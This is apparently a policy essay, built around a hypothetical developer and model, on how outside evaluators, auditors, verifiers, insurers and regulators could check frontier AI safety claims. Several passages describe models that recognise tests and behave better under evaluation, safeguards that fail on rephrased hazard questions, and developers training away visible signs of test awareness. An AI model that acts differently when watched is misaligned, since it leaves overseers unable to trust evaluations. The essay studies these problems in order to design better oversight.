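An evaluator can detect this without seeing the training data by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. With 500 old and 500 new tasks, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a 10-point gap would exceed it. The new tasks have to be as difficult as the old ones, which the evaluator can check by trying both sets on models that finished training before the public test appeared, since those models can't have seen either set. In 2024, staff at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new questions to match a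 popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time hardly dropped. The effect of contamination therefore varies too much between models to correct by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of practice questions that resemble a test's questions without copying them. This may be a perfectly good way to teach the model. SPEC's rule sensibly suggests judging this training by whether the improvement carries over to work outside the test.

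Contamination in a hazard test would work against Alder, because Heron would look more dangerous than it is if it had memorised answers to the virus questions. The greater worry is that Alder trains Heron to refuse well-known hazard questions, but Heron still helps when someone asks for the same thing in unfamiliar words. A conscientious safety team could cause this by accident if it used public hazard questions as training examples.

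### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect signs that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. Evaluators look for evidence of this in the model's written reasoning. In recent tests of leading models, the share of samples with such evidence has ranged from a small minority to more than half, depending on the model and how artificial the situation was. Apollo's finding for GPT-5.5 is towards the top of that range.

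These rates are hard to interpret. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the true rate could be higher. But a remark that a task looks like a test doesn't show that the model acted differently because of it. Evaluators also need to know how often the model makes the same remark in ordinary use. If it does so just as often there, the remark is weak evidence that the model can tell tests from real work. Most importantly, these rates don't measure whether the model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test.

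The comparison with Volkswagen does not extend to how the behaviour arises. People designed the defeat device for a purpose and knew what it did. Contag and colleagues complicate this slightly with strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, created the code and Volkswagen then enabled it. They could also find the device by searching the software. Their program flagged a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924 versions it analysed, taking under two minutes per version on average.

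A language model can learn to recognise tests during ordinary training, with no equivalent passage of code to find. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers reward good behaviour in exercises that look like tests. A charity or a government laboratory that trained a model in the same way would probably have the same problem, so replacing Alder with a developer that had nothing to gain would not make Heron's test results trustworthy.

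Alder's interests still affect how it responds to the problem. If its staff find that Heron behaves better in tests, they can delay the release and tell the evaluators. Or they could train Heron until the written signs disappear, without checking whether it still behaves differently in tests. They might see this as progress, but it would leave outside evaluators with less evidence than before.

American emissions law defines a defeat device without mentioning motive. As Contag and colleagues quote it, a defeat device is one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use, with exceptions such as starting the engine. A rule for AI could likewise depend only on whether a model's safeguards work less well in ordinary use than in tests, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone had planned the difference. That difference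 would be harder to measure than NOx emissions. NOx does well on the first two of the four questions asked about coal and grain, because it has a clear unit and a second team can measure the same car again.

### Fresh questions, real use and surprise

Private questions are the simplest protection against contamination, but the developer can usually record them when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers. Techniques like the one Google DeepMind tried, which hides the questions from the developer, would help. Otherwise evaluators need to keep writing new questions, which costs money, and small batches give imprecise results. New questions also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, since even a new artificial situation may look artificial.

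Measuring real use, as West Virginia University did with cars, deals with both problems. An evaluator could take a random sample of the work a model does for customers or the developer's own staff, with personal details removed, and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. This is practical for fairly common faults. If Heron disobeys its instructions in one task in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one case, provided the reviewers can recognise it. For a fault that occurs once in a million tasks, the same chance would require a sample of about three million. Evaluators would learn almost nothing from ordinary use about whether Heron could help to make a virus, because hardly any customers ask, so they still have to rely on tests for that.

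Customers also start using a model only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. The developer's own staff often use it for weeks before release, so evaluators who can see that work could catch some problems earlier.

An evaluator could check on Alder unannounced by buying access to Heron through an ordinary account and repeating some of the tests at random times. This would help show whether customers get the same model, with the same safeguards, that Alder submitted for evaluation. Alder would find it hard to prepare for these checks, as carmakers did with the extra American tests. But Heron may still detect that it is being tested. To reduce that risk, evaluators can build their tests from real tasks that customers have given the model, and check whether its written reasoning mentions testing more often during the tests than in everyday work.

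## Which institutional designs are on offer, and what does each fix?

Evaluators can test a model by surprise or sample its everyday work only if someone gives them access, pays them and lets them report what they find. Companies, legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to arrange this, and a few are already in force. The easiest way to compare them is to see how each would handle the same claim.

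Alder claims that Heron is below the danger threshold because it scored 57% on the virus questions and the threshold is 60%. Suppose Alder recorded the score honestly, but a more patient team could have got 66% out of Heron on new questions. Suppose also that the threshold, which Alder chose itself, is too lenient because a model scoring 50% could already give an amateur dangerous help. Alder's claim then has two faults, weak elicitation and a badly placed threshold, and an outsider who checks only Alder's records will find neither.

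### A promise to hire an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to set up internal controls on its models, assign an internal team to check them, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

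If Alder signed, it could choose the auditor, pay it and decide what to show it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet to set the standards themselves. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four promises mentions publication. Alder tested Heron with its own tools and compared the score with its own threshold, as it had planned, so an auditor could truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended.

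The timetable is also odd, because the auditors may arrive a month before there is much to audit against. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor that spends January helping to write the standards will later have to judge its own advice.

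The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord, because it lets auditors report bad news without going through the managers who want to release a model. After Enron, Congress went further and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. The accord's signatories promised only that their committees would oversee the auditors and receive their reports.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Under the accord, nobody outside the company audits them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain if companies had to use accredited auditors, but the question is still a good one.

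### An auditor that the law requires

Illinois will require outside audits, starting in 2028, of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Governor Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first law in any American state to require such an audit.

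Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Alder would still choose and pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. This two-way ban closes the gap that let grain companies' officials sit on the board of a grain inspection agency, at least where a company owns part of its auditor. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

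The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, but Alder can make it read documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. Alder must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward, so an investigator could presumably seek it later.

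The auditor mainly judges whether Alder has "substantially complied" with the Act, which requires Alder to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Alder defines the danger thresholds in that framework. A conscientious auditor would find the 60% rule, check the logs, confirm the 57% and sign. It would catch an invented score or a missing safeguard, but would have no duty to look for a better way to test Heron.

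Another part of the Act could do more about Alder's claim. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is in the same section as the duties the auditor must check, so the auditor should presumably check Alder's press release too. Alder would have trouble showing that 114 correct answers made it reasonable to announce that Heron "cannot help anyone to make a biological weapon". It would be much safer for Alder to say "Heron scored below our threshold". If the law leads developers to report results like this instead of making broad safety claims, readers will be better informed even if nobody tests the model again.

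The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce them. A million dollars is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers. The audit is also annual, so customers could use Heron for most of a year before anyone outside Alder reported on it.

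The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't require a licence. No supervisor checks their audits, and Alder can rehire an auditor that does poor work.

### Licensed verifiers

Under another group of proposals, the government would set the results that developers have to achieve and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers achieve them. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do and that detailed rules soon go out of date, while private verifiers can keep improving their methods.

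The main federal version is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a verifier. An official in the Department of Commerce would license and oversee the verifiers. A commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, gives the cut-off for very large developers as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion spent on AI development over three years.

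According to BillTrack50's summary, the verifier has to judge whether the developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor has no such duty, which is the important difference for Heron. A verifier could tell Alder that 60% is too high, or that a framework requiring only one team's attempt at elicitation isn't good enough.

It is less clear how much testing the verifier would do itself. In June, Fathom, the non-profit that has done most to promote the idea, described an earlier draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. It called the proposal "an independent crash test of the products themselves", with the government deciding how much risk is acceptable. Such a test could find Heron's 66%, but a verifier that mainly reviews a written framework might approve a very good document and miss poor testing.

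The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. This would give verifiers a reason to be lenient, as New York's licensed emissions garages had. Alder, for example, could hire a licensed verifier that would accept its threshold even if three others would reject it.

Fathom (2026) replies that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes, because the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves faulty. That should work for faults that show up often, but it would be very slow for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient verifier has five clients, and each client's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The verifier could expect to keep its licence for about 20 years before the first disaster exposed it. Officials would need to repeat some of its work long before then. The bill would have the Government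 Accountability Office, which investigated grain inspection under its former name, review the market for verifiers every year. That would be useful, but it isn't the same as checking whether a particular verifier was right about Heron.

The bill may also give officials too little power to act on a bad report. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". However, the fines for breaking the transparency and reporting rules are heavier than in Illinois. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

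The bill is unlikely to pass soon. In September Jay Obernolte, one of its sponsors, hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and a member has to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and it is unclear what their AI legislation will look like (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The outcome also matters to Illinois, because the bill would replace the state's law with federal rules.

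States have tried to encourage developers to use licensed verifiers by offering some legal protection in return. California's SB 813 would have protected a developer from some lawsuits if it met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the bill failed in this year's session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department can approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it from liability.

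Connecticut's version seems better, because people harmed by a product have a strong reason to prove its certificate wrong, and full protection would take away much of that reason. But even partial protection makes a certificate worth money, which gives Alder more reason to look for a verifier that will grant one.

### A government that can test the model itself

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer has followed the law, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI developers, and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

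Alder couldn't choose these experts, stop paying them or keep them out. They could spend weeks on better prompts and tools, reach 66%, and question whether 60% was a sensible threshold. This deals with both faults in Alder's claim.

However, the Commission needs a reason to use its power on Heron, and a reported score below the threshold doesn't provide one. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, but the panel also has to suspect something first. A few unannounced evaluations each year, chosen partly at random, would help, though the Commission would have to fit them within the purposes that the Act allows.

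Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice normally arrange their own outside evaluations. According to Tech Policy Press, the Code lets a developer do without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is realistic while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to want more of them.

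The Commission has interests of its own, since it wants companies to invest in AI in Europe. Most of the leading developers are American, so critics may accuse it of protectionism when it is strict and of giving in to Washington when it is lenient. Its power to impose fines is too new for anyone to judge how the Commission will use it.

In the United States, Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models and says outside audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. An American agency would have the advantage of being close to most of the companies, but it would belong to a government that wants them to win.

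### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a different remedy in Tech Policy Press in 2025. AI companies would pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. Four companies contributing $50 million each would match the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture.

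For Heron, the fund would send a team that didn't need another contract from Alder. The team would have no financial reason to stop at 57%, and the fund could pay a second team to try again. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors between companies after a set period, giving them a protected way to report interference, and punishing companies that retaliate.

Alder could still stop contributing if it disliked the results, unless a law made it pay. Its contribution would also depend on capital spending that it reports itself, so it could pay less by classifying some of its buildings as unrelated to general-purpose AI. This is a minor problem, since auditors already check companies' spending.

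Control of the fund matters more. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and bring the founders together. The fund's staff would then have little reason to favour Alder over its competitors, but they might be reluctant to publish findings that made the whole industry look dangerous. The fund would also be the main customer for many small assessors, and they would learn what kind of findings its staff preferred. The proposal includes people from outside the industry in the fund's management, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

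The fund would solve the problem of payment but not of access. Even a well-funded assessor would probably do worse than Alder's own staff if it had no access to the version of Heron without safeguards.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimates a model's risk may have to pay for the damage. An auditor usually loses little when it wrongly approves a model. The insurer's interests would also be opposed to the developer's, and it would have money and, if the policy required it, access to Heron.

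Suppose Alder buys cover of up to $1 billion. An insurer that believes Alder's score of 57% might put the chance of a disaster next year at 0.1% and expect to pay out $1 million. If it knew about the 66%, it might put the chance at 0.5% and expect to pay out $5 million. By accepting Alder's score, it would undercharge by about $4 million a year, so it would gladly pay $1 million for a better test.

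The main weakness is that the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. With the same figures, if the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the higher probability adds $400 million a year to the expected harm to everyone but only $4 million to the insurer's expected payments. A $10 million test would be well worth it for the public but not for the insurer. Raising the limit would help, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay without going bankrupt.

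Insurers also have little experience on which to base prices for AI risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a steam boiler exploded in a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection companies, which now test cars and medical devices. Boilers failed often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and the damage was usually limited to the owner's building. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, and one failure could affect many policyholders in many countries at once.

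An insurer that gets the price wrong may not find out for a long time. If the annual risk of a claim is 0.5%, it has about a 95% chance of collecting premiums for ten years without one. By then, the manager who accepted Alder's score may have had several bonuses and left. Competition could make this worse, because Alder would take its business to whichever insurer was least concerned about the risk.

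Supporters of insurance can fairly reply that a rough price is better than none, and that insurers already cover some rare disasters. Insurers could also share the largest losses with other insurers or the government. But if the government pays for losses above a set limit, the insurer has less reason to worry about them, so the government would need its own checks.

Insurance also depends on the courts, because an insurer pays only if Alder is liable. It may be very hard to prove that a criminal learned a crucial step from Heron rather than from a textbook. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance would need strong liability laws to work. A rule that only requires companies to buy insurance will also achieve very little if ordinary policies exclude the worst risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and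 to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

Insurers would have little reason to publish their test results, because competitors could use them. A rule could instead require them to publish the premium and the coverage limit. If Heron's premium rose from $1 million to $5 million, outsiders would see a change that a pass/fail certificate would not show.

### Grading the audit and checking the auditor

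"Independently audited" could mean that an auditor spent an afternoon reading Alder's documents or six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation at higher levels.

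They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

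A level rates the strength of the audit, and buyers may well mistake it for a rating of the model's safety. Even the fourth level would not settle Alder's claim by itself, because Alder's staff failed to get the best out of Heron but didn't deceive anybody. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They also want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. If Alder gave Heron a better search tool in March, the 57% result from January would no longer count.

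One proposal is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the American accounting board, with standards that the government approves. A separate programme would certify auditors at different levels and endorse them for specialities, so a firm that was good at computer security couldn't present itself as an expert on biological viruses.

Such a body needs money that the audited companies can't withhold. The American accounting board gets most of its income from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of audits. That may be the quickest way to start, but if contributions stay voluntary, a developer that dislikes strict auditors can stop funding the body that keeps them strict.

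The body would also have to repeat some tests. Its inspectors could read a complete file on Heron, with every run recorded and every conflict of interest disclosed, and learn nothing about the missing nine points. A second team free to try different methods might find them.

### Objections to any outside check

The shortage of experts affects every design. Amuse on X compares it to bridge inspections for which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so that the shortage works like a ban. If each firm could handle only one case at a time, the three would finish four a year. The FRONTIER Act's high cut-off helps, since few companies would need a licensed verifier. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia so that no single firm needs every skill, but this wouldn't increase the number of experts. For some years, regulators will probably have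 to choose between checking a few models well and checking many badly. They should begin with the hazards where a false all-clear would do the most damage.

Companies object that outsiders may leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. But strict controls can make an audit hard to check. If Alder uses its right under the Illinois law to forbid notes, the auditor may be unable to show how it reached its conclusion, and a later inspector would have nothing to examine. It would be better to let auditors keep full notes in a secure room at Alder and give the inspector access to it.

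The cost of audits falls hardest on small companies. A $2 million audit is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.004% for one earning $50 billion. Legislators have responded by exempting smaller companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new developer with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the audit in Illinois, even if it had trained the world's most capable model. A rule based on the model's capabilities would match the danger better, but somebody would first have to measure them. A public fund could avoid most of this problem by paying for the first test of a small company's model.

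Capture, in which companies gain control over those meant to check them, is harder to prevent. Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists are backing parts of the FRONTIER Act. A large developer can gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but it may also honestly want uniform rules, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that those parts are weak. Ministers can put pressure on government testers, and contributors can do the same to a common fund. Dividing the work makes capture more difficult. If one body chooses Alder's evaluator, another collects the money and a third repeats a sample of the tests, Alder has to influence all three.

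The last objection is that a weak check may be worse than none because people relax. After signing the accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal. How much confidence a pass deserves depends on how often the check catches dangerous models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a weak check passes all the safe ones and 80 of the dangerous ones. Then 80 of the 980 models that pass are dangerous, or 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% before the check. A stronger check that passed all the safe models but only 20 of the dangerous ones would reduce this to 2.2%.

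Supporters of audits reply that a weak audit system can improve, as American grain inspection eventually did, and that waiting for a perfect one leaves developers to evaluate themselves. That is reasonable as long as nobody uses a pass from a weak audit to justify relaxing a safeguard. Publishing how hard the evaluators tried and what they could not examine would make that mistake less likely.

The table shows how each design applies to Alder and Heron, assuming Alder is large enough for the rules to cover it. A dash again marks a point on which there is no claim.

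| Design | Who selects and who pays | Access and publication | Who checks the checker | What happens to Alder's claim | Distortion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Alder does both | Alder decides access; reports go to its board | Alder's board committee | Auditor confirms that Alder followed its own plan | Alder can choose a lenient auditor, or withdraw |
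| Illinois law (audits from 2028) | Alder does both; fee can't depend on the result | Whatever the auditor reasonably needs; Alder publishes a redacted report | No licensing body | Auditor catches a false score or a broken rule, but can miss both faults | Alder sets the threshold and can rehire the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Alder typically does both, from licensed verifiers | – | Department of Commerce | Verifier can reject the threshold; may or may not retest | Alder can shop among verifiers |
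| Connecticut pilot | Companies typically do both, from up to five approved verifiers | – | State consumer-protection department | A certificate would help Alder in court | A certificate is worth money, which encourages shopping |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | Commission selects; the public pays | Alder must give access; publication – | EU courts can review its fines | Experts can find both faults | Commission needs a reason to look, and has political interests |
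| Common fund (proposal) | Fund selects; developers pay jointly | Alder still controls access unless a law intervenes | Independent management; accreditation later | A second team is likelier to find the 66% | Contributors can stop paying, and share an interest in mild findings |
| Compulsory insurance (proposal) | Insurer can select the tester; Alder pays through its premium | Policy can require access; results may stay private | Insurer's own losses | Insurer pays for a better test if that costs less than mispricing the risk | Insurer has little reason to consider damage above the limit |
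| Assurance levels and an "auditor of auditors" (proposal) | Alder, on standard terms; other ways of paying still to be worked out | Deeper access at higher levels; public may get a redacted report | Accrediting body with government-approved standards | Readers learn how far the auditor relied on Alder | Readers may mistake a thorough audit for a safe model |
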